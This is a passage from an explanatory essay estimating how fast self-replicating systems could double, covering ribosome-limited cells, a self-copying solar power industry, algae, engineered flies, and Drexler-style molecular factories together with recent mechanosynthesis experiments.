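Mehta and Kondev also try to derive the limit from basic physics. They calculate how often molecules collide and what fraction of collisions have enough energy to form a bond. If the energy barrier to forming a bond is 0.5 electronvolts, the doubling time is 480 seconds, close to the observed limit. But a barrier of 0.4 electronvolts gives 10 seconds, and a barrier of 1 electronvolt gives thousands of years. The 500-second limit therefore depends on how ribosomes work, not on basic physics alone, and a replicator of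 the same size with a faster assembler or fewer parts could double more quickly.

When energy is scarce, small size does not make copying fast. For such cases, Mehta and Kondev calculate the copying time by dividing the energy a cell needs for a copy by the power it can collect, which is again the own-mass production time. For bacteria deep in the ocean crust, which live on traces of dissolved hydrogen, this gives doubling times of 1 to 100 years, consistent with observations. Some of these bacteria may therefore copy themselves more slowly than the factories NASA proposed for the Moon.

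### A solar power system designed to copy itself

A large industry that copies itself also has to copy its power supply. Binder asks how quickly a power system could double if engineers designed it only for that purpose. He assumes decades of engineering progress but no molecular manufacturing. He chooses solar power. Fossil fuels and nuclear fission have similar minimum energy payback times of days to weeks, but fossil fuels are finite and release carbon dioxide, and nuclear plants take a long time to build.

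Energy payback time limits growth. If a panel takes 100 MJ to build and delivers 10 MJ a day, it takes ten days to produce the energy used to build it. A population of such panels cannot grow faster than 10% per day, compounded continuously, so it needs at least 6.9 days to double, even if nothing else limits growth.

Today's silicon panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to survive 25 years outdoors. That durability has little value in an industry that doubles every few weeks. At one doubling every 16 days, the stock of panels would grow millions of times larger within a year, and replacing the original ones would take a tiny fraction of the industry's output. Binder therefore designs every component to last one year.

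His panel is a plastic film, like the sheeting farmers lay over soil, which machines would unroll and staple to the ground. It contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light so strongly that each layer can be half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The film weighs about 100 grams per square metre, most of it plastic. At a sunny site it would average 40 watts per square metre over day and night, or about 400 W/kg. Making the film takes about 4 MJ per square metre, which it would generate in 1.2 days. That is faster than today's industry mainly because the film is so thin, which gives it a high power per kilogram.

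The rest of the power system adds to the payback time:

- **Local wiring:** Copper cables carry the current up to 50 metres to a converter, which raises the voltage. The wiring and converters bring the payback time to 1.7 days. Binder uses silicon switches in the converter, because the better material, silicon carbide, grows too slowly for an industry in such a hurry.
- **Transmission:** Aluminium lines on steel towers carry the power to where industry needs it. A 1,000 km line brings the payback time to 12.3 days.
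- **Storage:** Binder uses iron–air batteries, which store energy by turning iron ore into metal and release it by letting the metal rust. Chemical bonds limit how much energy any battery can hold, and they also determine how much energy its materials take to make. Most batteries therefore take much more energy to build than they can store, so Binder chose one whose main ingredient is almost free. It returns only about 55% of the energy put in.

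Storage lengthens the energy payback time if the power is used near the panels, but shortens it if the power is sent a long distance, because a line that carries power only during the day needs about 2.5 times as much metal as one that carries the same average power around the clock. With storage, the 1,000 km system generates the energy used to build it in 10.4 days instead of 12.3. If making each material took only the Gibbs minimum energy, this would take 3.4 days.

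### Adding the factories and the delays

A payback time of 10.4 days would let the system double in about a week if the factories that build it took no energy to make. In ordinary industry, the energy used to build a smelter adds little to the energy needed per tonne of metal, because it is spread over decades of output. It adds much more when industry doubles every two weeks, because most smelters are new and have produced little metal.

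Binder accounts for this with a breakeven time for each process, which is how long a plant must run before the energy passing through it equals the energy that built it. An aluminium smelting cell takes 2.6 million MJ to build and produces metal that embodies about 62 million MJ in a year, so it breaks even in about 16 days. The breakeven time is 78 days for making transmission towers and 151 for making the silicon switches. If the industry grows at a rate g, a plant with breakeven time b multiplies the energy cost of its process by 1 + gb. Summing over all 36 processes gives

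gT + g²K = 1.

T is the payback time with factories left out. K is the sum of each process's contribution to T multiplied by that process's breakeven time. For the 1,000 km system with storage, T is 10.4 days and K is 154 days². Solving for the growth rate g gives 0.054 per day, or a doubling time of 13 days.

Delays slow growth further, because energy spent early cannot be used for other growth in the meantime. Energy spent τ days before the system delivers power counts e^(gτ) times as much. For the power system itself the average delay is only two or three days, partly because new panels have to wait for sunrise. Most factories take two to three weeks to build and start. The hottest ones take up to five, because their linings crack if they heat up too quickly. These delays lengthen the doubling time from 13 to 16 days. The results for all four designs are:

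| Power system | Payback time without factories | Shortest doubling time with factories | With delays as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the panels, no storage | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| At the panels, with storage | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km away, no storage | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km away, with storage | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |

In the fastest design, more than four-fifths of the energy spent on growth, before delays, goes into building factories, so further savings on panels and wiring bring diminishing returns. If the system took a quarter of the energy per watt, it would also need a quarter of the factory capacity, but its doubling time would fall by only about half.

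### How reliable the estimate is

The panel depends on perovskite cells that nobody yet makes at large scale. The best laboratory cells convert 28% of sunlight into electricity, and Binder assumes 25% for a full-sized film that lasts a year outdoors. His batteries depend on a catalyst that has worked for hundreds of hours in tests but would need to last a year. If it failed, replacing it with a simpler catalyst would only lower the battery's efficiency from about 55% to 50%.

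The estimates for the factories are less certain than those for the panels. Binder used an AI model, Claude, to work out the lightest plant for each process and how long it would take to build, so the designs are rough and untested. He checked the result by assuming that factories need as much equipment as they do today. The doubling time for the 1,000 km system with storage, before delays, then rises from 13 days to 32. Light factories therefore speed up doubling, but it takes about a month even without them.

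The estimate also assumes that robots are plentiful and that materials never wait between steps. This may be optimistic, since a few days of waiting at each stage would exceed the processing time. However, Binder finds that adding up to 12 days of transport or waiting to every link in the supply chain leaves the doubling time between about ten days and a month. The doubling time would still be a matter of weeks if these inputs were badly wrong, although no single figure in the table is very reliable.

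Some raw materials would run short well before sunlight did. The world now uses about 18 terawatts of power. A system of this design producing 100 terawatts would need more caesium and iodine than known reserves contain. Doubling every 16 days, it would reach that size about six weeks after passing 18 terawatts. Iodine is available from seawater, and Binder thinks perovskite cells without caesium should be possible. Tin would run short at about 1,000 terawatts. Covering all the world's land with solar cells would yield about 6,000 terawatts, which the system would reach less than five months after passing 18 terawatts.

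These doubling times show the fastest the economy could grow and are not forecasts. Binder counts only the power system and the factories that build it, and including other industries could slow growth but not speed it up. He thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow it much, but vehicles, robots and computer chips might, because they need longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing. In his model of existing industry, even free energy shortens the doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half, because machine tools and steel then become the bottleneck.

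### What this means for small machines

Small machines need as much material per watt as large ones to store power overnight and send it long distances. The strength of chemical bonds limits how much energy a kilogram of battery can hold, whatever the battery's size. A power line needs the same amount of metal per watt whether it supplies large machines or small ones. Binder concludes that an economy based on nanotechnology would still take weeks to double if it relied on both overnight storage and long-distance transmission.

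Machines that do all their work in place could avoid this overhead. The thickness of their solar collectors would then limit their copying speed, and Binder cannot rule out on energy grounds that their energy production could double in several days. Algae already double faster, but he argues that nothing like them could power a real economy, because they cannot generate electricity, form large stable structures or send energy over long distances.

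Large machines can also avoid most of the energy needed for transmission if industry is built next to the panels. A computing centre that draws a gigawatt would need about 25 square kilometres of Binder's film, so its power would travel only a few kilometres. Even a 100 km line adds just one day to the energy payback time. The fastest large design still takes about nine days, mainly because of the energy and time needed to build separate factories. A small replicator carries its factory inside it and must also spend energy and time copying that factory. It would beat nine days only if its internal machinery made up for the energy used to build it much sooner than Binder's smelters and factories do, as the machinery inside algae evidently does.

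## Replicators that need only sunlight, air, water and soil

An environmental replicator has no suppliers, so nothing else has to multiply along with it. Ordinary factories can multiply only as fast as their slowest-growing supplier, and they also have to wait for goods to travel between sites. In Binder's solar power system, materials pass through two or three transport stages between the mine and the finished installation, so three days of waiting at each stage would add six to nine days.

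The table lists what an alga and an industrial robot each need in order to make a copy.

| Need | Single-celled alga | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Sunlight, which its own pigments absorb | Electricity from power stations and power lines |
| Main materials | Carbon dioxide and water | Steel, aluminium and plastics from mines, smelters and chemical plants |
| Minor materials | Dissolved nitrogen, phosphorus, iron and traces of other elements | Copper for motors, rare-earth metals for magnets, very pure silicon |
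| Control | DNA, which it copies itself | Chips from a chip plant, and software |
| Tools | Enzymes and ribosomes, which it makes itself | Furnaces, machine tools and other robots |
| Transport | Moving water | Trucks, ships, roads and ports |

Nearly everything in the robot's column comes from other factories, which need inputs of their own. The alga gets everything in its column that it does not make itself from its surroundings, so one cell is a complete seed. Such a cell weighs about 10⁻¹⁴ kg and needs 63 doublings to reach 100 tonnes, the mass of the seed NASA planned for the Moon. At one doubling a day, starting from a single cell instead of 100 tonnes would add about two months.

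The disadvantage of having no suppliers is that a replicator can use only the materials around it. An alga stops growing in water without iron, whereas a factory that runs out of iron can order more from another continent.

### Moore's artificial living plants

Moore's seashore plants would be made of ordinary machinery but would be self-sufficient, like algae. Each would turn sunlight into power with a solar battery or a steam engine. Moore chose the seashore as the first site because it offers sunlight, air, water and soil in one place. He suggested that later models could float on the open ocean or stand in deserts that had no other industrial use.

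The site would restrict what the plants could be made of. For example, a tonne of sea water contains more than a kilogram of magnesium, a light metal that conducts electricity, but less than a milligram of copper. People would harvest mature plants and use their magnesium and other materials in other machines. If the population doubled every year, the owner could harvest half of it each year without reducing the stock.

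Nobody has built one of Moore's plants. Moore described what they would do but left the detailed design to others, and no machine since has made its own wires and gears from sea water and sand, let alone a copy of itself. The main difficulty is that each plant would need its own equipment for extracting metal, drawing wire, cutting gears and assembling relays, whereas thousands of users in a factory town can share one wire mill.

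### How fast living replicators grow

Organisms show what environmental replicators can achieve, although the fastest growth rates come from favourable conditions that people provide.

| Organism | Doubling time | Conditions | Lives on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest microalgae and cyanobacteria | About 2 hours | Warm, bright cultures with plenty of nutrients | Light, carbon dioxide, water, minerals |
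| Duckweed | 1.3 to 4.5 days | Laboratory culture | Light, carbon dioxide, water, minerals |
| Fruit flies | 1 to 2 days | 29°C, unlimited food, no early deaths | Food made by other organisms |
| Rats | About 6 weeks | Good conditions | Food made by other organisms |

The algae figure is Binder's, and lorentz manifold cited the duckweed range, adding that a few recorded figures are slightly below a day. The animal figures come from Davidson and Hadshar, who took the rat figure from an Indian school textbook.

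Their fruit-fly figure is calculated, not measured. It starts with one adult pair and assumes the female lays 100 eggs a day, about the most a fruit fly can lay. An egg takes seven days to become an adult, so after eight days the eggs from the first two days have become 200 new flies. The population has grown a hundredfold, or doubled every 1.2 days. Any deaths among the eggs and larvae would slow growth.

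Of the organisms in the table, only algae, cyanobacteria and duckweed are environmental replicators. Flies and rats reproduce quickly, but only where plants or microbes have already made their food.

Even algae keep up their fastest growth only while they are sparse. A square metre of sunny ground receives about 200 watts on average over day and night. A good algal pond stores roughly 2% of that as new growth, or S = 4 watts per square metre. Dry algae contain about e = 20 MJ/kg. If the pond holds m kilograms of dry algae per square metre, sunlight alone sets a minimum doubling time of

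t = 0.69 × e × m / S.

The minimum doubling time is two hours at 2 grams per square metre, a day at 25 grams, and 16 days at 400 grams. Once the algae absorb all the light, growth is no longer exponential, and the pond adds about 17 grams per square metre each day however many cells it contains.

Photosynthesis is a slow way to collect energy. Binder's plastic solar film takes 1.2 days to generate the energy used to make it. Algae with the same dry weight per square metre would need almost six days, because they store energy at only a tenth of the rate at which the film delivers it. Algae can still double in hours because a sparse population has very little mass per square metre of sunlight, and because each cell already contains its own factory.

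If algae covered the whole Earth at 400 grams of dry mass per square metre, they would weigh about as much as everything humans have built, counting the water in their cells. If light were the only limit, they could grow that layer from almost nothing in about 23 days, though by the end they would take 16 days to double, the same as Binder's solar power system with storage and a 1,000 km power line. But in most of the ocean, they would run out of nitrogen, phosphorus or iron long before they ran out of light.

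### Animals with brains as a guide to top speed

Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate how fast an industrial explosion could eventually become, even though bacteria and algae multiply faster. They think a bacterium couldn't do everything needed to rebuild an economy, whereas an animal with a brain can carry out complicated behaviour based on what it senses. Fruit flies have brains, and their populations can double in days. Flies are weak and not very intelligent, so Davidson and Hadshar offer rats as a more cautious example. They conclude that days or weeks is a reasonable upper bound on how fast robot populations could double.

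A reader of the paper objected that biology shows a replication speed that is certainly possible but does not set an upper limit, just as a cheetah's speed does not limit a vehicle's. The reader argued that nothing suggests evolution has found the fastest possible doubling time, and that a very capable designer should be able to beat biology's.

The objection's logic is sound. Evolution selects animals for surviving predators, winters and competitors as well as for fast growth, so a designer who cared only about growth could probably do better. But flies and rats don't prove that an economy could double in days or weeks, because they only turn food into more flies and rats, while an economy must also make things like motors. The animal figures are best treated as a rough guess, which could be too slow for replicators that only copy themselves and too fast for those that also do useful work.

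### Could engineered flies grow an industry?

The commenter proposed growing a gram of engineered flies into large robots to combine an insect's growth rate with the usefulness of a large body. If their total mass doubled every two days, the flies would weigh a billion tonnes after about 100 days, enough to merge into ten billion robots.

Another commenter asked why flies were needed to produce biomass, since the world's rice fields already leave about a billion tonnes of straw each year, costing perhaps $165 billion. The proposer answered that the purpose of the flies was to remove the need for a supply chain that makes advanced parts, not to produce biomass. Laboratories would need scarce equipment to make the first few flies, but afterwards cheap food would be enough to multiply cells that contain the designed DNA.

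The arithmetic is correct, but many correct calculations of exponential growth describe impossible outcomes. Dercuano's *Gardening machines* calculates that yogurt bacteria doubling every four hours would fill the observable universe in less than two months if they had enough milk.

Food is a problem for the flies too. Suppose they are 70% water and turn a quarter of the dry weight of their food into dry body mass. A billion tonnes of flies would then need about 1.2 billion tonnes of dry food. That is less than half of the world's annual grain harvest, but the flies would eat half of that food in the last two days, or about 300 million tonnes a day. The world's farms produce only about 8 million tonnes of grain a day, so someone would have to store nearly all the food in advance and deliver it to the flies, which takes trucks, ships and warehouses. If the flies kept doubling, in less than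 three weeks they would need as much food as the entire biosphere contains.

Sunlight could not supply the food as fast as the flies ate it. A good algal pond grows 17 grams per square metre per day, so growing 300 million tonnes a day would take 17 million square kilometres, roughly the area of Russia. An engineered organism that lived directly on sunlight would need only a quarter of that area, because it would avoid the losses from eating. But it would have to spread out like a plant, so the scheme would lose the advantage of compact, mobile flies.

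Crowding would also make it hard for the flies to shed heat. If half the energy in their food became heat, they would give off about 30 terawatts during the last two days, well above the world's current power use. That is about 40 watts per kilogram of fly, enough to warm a tightly packed heap by 10°C in 15 minutes if no heat escaped. Spread out at 10 kg per square metre, the flies would cover an area the size of Iceland and give off twice as much heat per square metre as the average sunlight at a sunny site. People or robots could keep them on ventilated racks instead, but would have to build the racks.

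A smaller version avoids most of these problems. After 80 days the flies would weigh only a million tonnes and would have eaten about 1.2 million tonnes of food, which existing farms could easily spare. A million tonnes is enough for ten million robots, more than twice as many as factories use today. The robots would also have to eat. If each used about 100 watts, as a human body does, ten million would eat as much as a large city, and ten billion would eat more than all of humanity.

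Without a great deal of ordinary industry, the limits on food, light and heat therefore rule out fly-like growth to a billion tonnes, but not to a million tonnes. Whether growth to a million tonnes is possible depends on the merging step and on whether AI could design such organisms.

### Does self-sufficiency make replicators slow?

A general objection is that more self-sufficient replicators are slower. In *Nanotechnology, Self-Reproduction & Agile Manufacturing*, the computer scientist Nick Szabo (1994) argued that no bacterium is self-sufficient, because it relies on other organisms for food. He suggested that the simplest self-sufficient replicator may be the lichen, a partnership between a fungus and an alga or cyanobacterium, and noted that lichens reproduce slowly. He concluded that generality and speed probably trade off against each other.

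Lichens are an extreme example of slow growth, partly because many live on bare rock, where they spend much of their time dried out and inactive. Cyanobacteria are a better test. They need no organic food, and the fastest of them double in about two hours, compared with ten minutes for the fastest bacteria that eat food made by others. Living on raw inputs therefore seems to make the fastest microbes about 12 times slower. This supports Szabo's trade-off, but cyanobacteria still replicate far faster than any proposed factory.

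The penalty could be much larger for a machine that also makes other things. Suppose only a fraction s of a replicator's mass helps to make copies, and the rest consists of tools for other work that take as much effort per kilogram to copy. The doubling time is then 1/s times as long as it would be without those tools. If nine-tenths of the mass is tools for making ships, computers and medicines, doubling takes ten times as long. Duckweed largely avoids this penalty, since nearly all of its cells, as lorentz manifold notes, either photosynthesise or absorb nutrients directly.

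Ordinary industry avoids this burden through specialisation. One chip plant can serve millions of robots, so none of them has to carry chipmaking equipment. An all-purpose replicator has to include every process it needs, even those it uses only briefly for each copy. This works for an alga because all its machinery fits inside a cell, but it would not work for a robot that needed its own chip plant. Independence from suppliers is therefore most valuable to replicators that need only very small or very simple machinery.

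Szabo expected the same division of labour at molecular scale, with very fast machines that each make one class of products but cannot copy themselves. But he also thought flexibility would become more valuable as industry sped up, because the trillionth copy of a product earns very little. Manufacturers with spare machine time might then give up much of their efficiency for machines that can make many different things. That would favour all-purpose replicators in an already rich economy, but not necessarily in one still trying to grow as fast as possible.

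### Turning copies into an economy

Binder objects that algae are of limited use because they can't supply electricity or build anything large. Trees build large, strong structures from air and water, but they grow far more slowly than algae, as expected if extra structure slows growth.

If people burned algae in power stations that turned a third of the algae's energy into electricity, a pond would yield about 1.3 watts per square metre, compared with 40 for Binder's film. Harvesting is also laborious, because each dry kilogram of algae from an outdoor pond typically comes mixed with about two tonnes of water. Algae might still supply an industrial economy with oils or the raw material for plastics, but they would not replace it, and factories would still have to double for the economy to double.

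Davidson and Hadshar suggest that replicators could get around this by multiplying first and later switching to building more complex machines. They might switch by instinct when certain conditions arise, or on instructions from an AI. When copying is fast, waiting to switch greatly increases the number of builders. If a population doubles every two days, starting to build two days early halves the number of builders.

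For this to work, the replicators have to accept detailed instructions. Ribosomes already do so at the molecular level. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* stresses that they build whatever protein their instructions specify and are essentially the same in bacteria, fruit flies and porcupines. But instructions for making a protein are very different from instructions for assembling a pump. Davidson and Hadshar note that a fly's brain, unlike a computer chip, has no machine code in which an AI could write arbitrary tasks.

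Researchers can at least steer living flies. The Rowland Institute's *Rayshubskiy lab “fly microbots” paper published in PNAS* (2025) describes an experiment that combined genetic changes with visual and scent cues that trigger the flies' own reflexes. Swarms of flies walked along chosen routes, traced words on the floor and hauled objects nearly as heavy as themselves. Directing where insects go and what they carry would be useful for transport, but building requires more, such as joining parts precisely and correcting mistakes.

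One commenter on the fly proposal suggested giving engineered flies microwave antennae so that a central AI could control each of them. The proposer likewise expected AIs to operate the large robots remotely, so that the robots would not need to be intelligent themselves. Remote control would remove that need, but it would make the replicators depend on some of the supply chain again, because the AIs would run on chips in data centres. The number of replicators the AIs could direct would depend on how fast industry built more chips and data centres.

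Replicators that need neither suppliers nor instructions would also be harder to stop, because nobody can withhold air or sunlight the way a factory's owner can halt its growth by withholding imported chips. If released into the open, such replicators might compete with living things for light, water and nutrients. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) lists limits on the most harmful kind, which would consume living matter, including how fast they could disperse, the energy and chemical elements they would need, the heat they would release and the resistance of ecosystems. Freitas gives most weight to people's readiness to stop them. A designer could make replicators easier to stop by having each depend on one ingredient that its surroundings lack, but the supply of that ingredient would then have to grow as fast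 as the replicators.

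## Building with molecules: designs for very small factories

Living cells already build with molecules, but only from materials that can form inside a cell. Molecular manufacturing is a proposal to build a much wider range of products by using stiff artificial machinery to hold molecules in chosen positions until they react.

In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift through a liquid or gas and collide at random. Chemists get the product they want by choosing ingredients and conditions that favour one reaction over others. In molecular manufacturing, a mechanical arm would determine which molecules meet and where, a process called mechanosynthesis. The arm would hold a molecular tool, a stiff molecule with a few reactive atoms at its tip. When the arm presses the tip against a workpiece, a new bond forms, and when it pulls back, some bond has to break. If the bond between the tip atoms and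 the rest of the tool breaks, those atoms stay on the workpiece, but if a bond inside the workpiece breaks instead, the tool pulls atoms out of it. Either way, the tool is then spent and must be replaced.

Random thermal motion could put atoms in the wrong place. Drexler's designs use short, thick arms because long, thin ones bend more easily. They also need energy barriers that block unwanted changes. In a 2013 Nanowerk article, he gives a typical minimum of 50 kT, or 50 times the typical energy of random molecular motion. The chance that a single vibration has that much energy is e⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 5 × 10²¹. Molecules vibrate around 10¹³ times a second, so an unwanted change at any one place would happen about once every 16 years.

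Large products would need designs that still work when some parts are faulty, as Drexler's technical work assumes. In a popular account that Freitas and Merkle quote, he says that designers could keep errors to one in a trillion operations, leaving just a few atoms out of place in a large product. But a kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so one error per trillion atoms would leave some 50 trillion out of place.

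### Drexler's desktop factory

A molecular arm moves its parts only a few nanometres at a time, so it could work very fast. Freitas and Merkle give figures, based on Drexler's book *Nanosystems* (1992), for machinery running at about a million cycles a second. An arm made of 5 million atoms would place 500,000 atoms a second, so it would take ten seconds to place as many as it contains. A mill, which is a molecular production line that repeats one operation, would be less versatile than an arm but faster. One made of 250,000 atoms would place a million a second, so it would place as many as it contains in a quarter of a second.

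Even so, one arm would need about three trillion years to build a kilogram of diamond. Drexler proposes running enormous numbers of arms and mills at once and joining their products in stages, which he calls convergent assembly. If each part consists of a thousand smaller parts and is ten times as long as they are, ten stages multiply length by ten billion. That is the difference between a small molecule, at a third of a nanometre, and a car, at about three metres.

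The desktop design in *Nanosystems* also has ten stages, though its products are smaller. As Freitas and Merkle summarise it, small organic molecules enter in solution, and the first machines sort and orient them. Mills then build them into blocks up to a thousandth of a millimetre across. Arms join these blocks into larger ones, and larger arms join those. The machines in each stage are bigger and slower than those in the stage before. The factory takes roughly an hour to make a product that weighs about a kilogram and measures about 20 cm. The factory also weighs about a kilogram, so it would produce its own mass about every hour, and could copy itself in that time if it could make all of its own parts.

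Drexler calculated all of these figures from established physics and chemistry. Nobody has built one of his arms or mills, let alone a complete stage, so nobody has measured their speed, error rate or output. The book opens with a list of capabilities it calls physically possible and practically realisable, including assembling a kilogram of objects in under 10,000 seconds (a little under three hours) and production systems that double the capital stock in the same time. Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, judges that the mathematics holds up well enough to be interesting, even if real machines turned out slower or weaker than the book suggests.

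Power requirements give a rough check on whether a factory could make its own mass in an hour. If making a kilogram of product took 10 MJ, a one-kilogram factory would have to handle about 2,800 watts to do so. That is far more than a kilogram of ordinary industrial machinery handles, but less than the 4,000 watts per dry kilogram of a fast-dividing bacterium. An hour is therefore plausible on energy grounds, provided that the process needs no more than a few times 10 MJ per kilogram and the factory can get rid of the heat.

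### A free-standing assembler

Freitas and Merkle's own design is much closer to the popular picture of a tiny self-copying machine. They developed the Merkle–Freitas assembler between 2000 and 2003 and kept it as simple as possible, so that people with much cruder tools might be able to build the first one.

Freitas and Merkle describe a design for a molecular assembler, a diamond box that floats in octane, a liquid hydrocarbon, inside a small chamber. The box takes in acetylene dissolved in the octane for carbon. In a vacuum inside the box, two arms build a product that slides out through the wall as it grows, and this product can be another assembler. The arms turn the leftover hydrogen into more octane, which the box releases. A sound generator outside the chamber sends ten million pressure pulses a second through the liquid. The pulses push a piston that drives the arms and steps them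 through their instructions, so the box needs no computer or power supply of its own.

| | Drexler's desktop factory | Merkle–Freitas assembler |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | About 1 kg | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg |
| Size | Fits on a desk | 334 × 100 × 60 nanometres |
| Feedstock | Small organic molecules in solution | Acetylene in octane, with traces of silicon and tin compounds |
| Machinery | Mills and arms in ten stages | Two arms |
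| Calculated time to copy itself | About an hour | Nine days or more |

The assembler would take nine days to copy itself, about a thousand times longer than living things of its size. Freitas and Merkle note that this is still at least ten times faster than conventional industrial machinery. The complete design has 203,908,873 atoms, about 92% of them in the walls and piston. To finish a copy in nine days, the arms together would have to place about 260 atoms a second, with about 38,000 pressure pulses for each atom.

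Judging by these two designs, a replicator's size may have little effect on how fast it copies itself. The desktop factory is about 3 × 10¹⁷ times as heavy as the assembler, yet on paper it copies itself some 200 times faster. It is also about 5,000 times faster than predicted for its mass by the line that Freitas and Merkle drew through their data on mass and copying time. The factory is fast because its molecular arms and mills repeat their movements around a million times a second, whereas pulses from outside have to step the assembler's arms through each job.

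### Small parts in a large machine

A molecular factory can therefore have the speed of tiny parts without being a tiny replicator. Phoenix and Drexler go further in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), arguing that free-living self-copying machines are unnecessary. A factory that people can see and switch off could build more factories on command, and production would still grow exponentially. It would not need to move about, live on natural materials or be able to evolve. Phoenix had already proposed such a factory in 2003. In the version Freitas and Merkle describe, the machinery makes blocks 200 nanometres across and joins them eight at a time into larger ones.

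This removes the main economic reason for building free-living replicators, although somebody might still build them as weapons or by accident. According to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Drexler also considers his analysis of small mobile assemblers more uncertain than his analysis of factory-style manufacturing.

The disadvantage of a desktop factory is that it needs outside supplies of purified chemicals, power, cooling and instructions. If one such factory and its copies each made another every hour, after 24 hours there would be 17 million of them, weighing 17,000 tonnes and using at least that much feedstock per hour. The world makes roughly 20,000 tonnes an hour of ethylene, one of the most widely produced organic chemicals. So within about a day, the number of factories could grow only as fast as the chemical industry that supplied them grew. They could make parts for new chemical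 plants, and probably better plants than today's, but somebody would still have to assemble the plants, connect them to power and supply them with carbon. The whole system might take weeks to double, even if each factory could copy itself in an hour.

Even the Merkle–Freitas assembler, though mechanically free-standing, is not an environmental replicator, because outside its chamber it would have no acetylene, power or instructions.

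### The dispute over whether the chemistry would work

The best-known critic of these designs was Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering hollow carbon molecules called fullerenes. In 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that putting every atom in its place would require "magic fingers" (as quoted by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, in its account of the dispute). A reaction involves many atoms around the place where the new bond forms, and Smalley argued that the many fingers needed to control them all would be too fat to fit. He argued that the fingers would also be sticky, so an atom might stay stuck to the finger that held it.

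Drexler replied that his designs have no such fingers. He proposed positioning whole reactive molecules, in which bonds to neighbouring atoms are enough to hold each atom in place. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes also work without fingers. The two men's letters appear in Baum (2003), *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

Smalley responded to the comparison with enzymes by arguing that enzymes work in water, so they cannot make anything that is unstable in water. Life has never made silicon crystals, steel or aluminium. Assemblers that used enzymes would be limited to much the same materials as living things, he argued, and otherwise Drexler was relying on a kind of chemistry that nobody had discovered.

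Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without them. Mechanical positioning would add control over where each reaction happens, and would prevent most side reactions by keeping molecules apart until they were meant to react. With suitable molecules, he expected a million or more reliable reactions per second.

In his last letter, Smalley accepted that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. The atoms have to move in a particular way as old bonds break and new ones form, and an arm that pushes from one side cannot guide all of them. He expected the reactions that worked reliably to make up "a very, very short list."

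By this point the disagreement was mostly about how many reactions simple positioning can control. Smalley's objection about fingers does not apply to Drexler's designs, and later experiments in a vacuum have shown that his claim that precise chemistry needs a liquid was too strong. His doubt that positioning could control enough reactions was better founded. An arm could build a complex machine only if it had a reliable reaction for every kind of bond in the machine, and no calculation in the exchange showed that it would have them all.

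The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review of US nanotechnology research, did not side with either man. Its committee found that the technical arguments for molecular manufacturing used accepted science. However, hardly anyone had demonstrated the key ideas in experiments, and calculating that a structure would be stable does not show how to build it. The committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency that such systems would eventually achieve. It recommended funding researchers who could test the ideas in the laboratory. It also compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space rockets, which was decades ahead of the hardware. The comparison favors Drexler because rockets did eventually reach space, but the same sentence also mentions space elevators, which nobody has built.

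Eight years later, the neuroscientist and nanotechnology researcher Adam Marblestone took a similar position in a conversation recorded by Open Philanthropy (2014). He said that many details of Drexler's vision might be wrong, but nobody had ruled out some form of programmable, atomically precise manufacturing in the long term.

### What laboratories can build

For decades, researchers have moved single atoms with the tips of scanning microscopes. Rintamaki recounts that in 1990 a group at IBM spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on very cold nickel. Xenon hardly bonds to anything, so this involved little chemistry. In 2003 a Japanese group used mechanical contact to remove silicon atoms from a silicon surface and put them back, which involves strong bonds. Few experiments of this kind followed over the next twenty years.

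In 2026, CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company whose researchers include Freitas and Merkle, reported the closest match so far to what Drexler proposed. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes a reversal of the usual microscope arrangement. Tool molecules stand on a silicon wafer, and the workpiece is a flat silicon chip on the moving probe above them. Each tool has three legs, a rigid cage and, at the top, a germanium atom holding a pair of carbon atoms under a protective iodine atom.

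To place one carbon pair, the researchers first remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip, which leaves two reactive sites. They knock the iodine off the tool with a voltage, line the tool up with the sites and switch the voltage off. Then they repeatedly lower the chip towards the tool and pull it back, going 0.05 nanometres deeper each time and taking an image after each attempt. When the image changes, the carbon has usually moved to the chip. They check the result with a fresh tool and use another for the next placement.

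Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, used the same method on bare silicon, where the tool sometimes left its carbon behind and sometimes pulled out a silicon atom. The results were:

| Operation | Successes |
|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair on a prepared site | 184 of 197 (93%) |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 (97%) |
| Extend one pair into a chain of four carbons | 45 of 49 (92%) |
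| Extend the other pair as well | 27 of 32 (84%) |
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 107 of 197 (54%) |
| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned tool | 163 of 163 (100%) |

The experiments partly support both sides of the old dispute. On bare silicon, simple pushing was unreliable, much as Smalley expected. But preparing the surface raised the success rate for placing carbon from 54% to 93% without an enzyme or liquid, which fits Drexler's claim that the right conditions would make such reactions more reliable. Changing the tool worked even better for removing silicon. Blue and colleagues credit this improvement to replacing the tool's germanium atom with carbon, but they also shortened its legs, so the two effects are hard to separate. Some reactions now work reliably, but very few.

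Both papers are preprints by a company with an interest in the result, and the researchers identify each product by comparing microscope images with simulations. But the success counts are clear, and they give a rough measure of how much progress is still needed.

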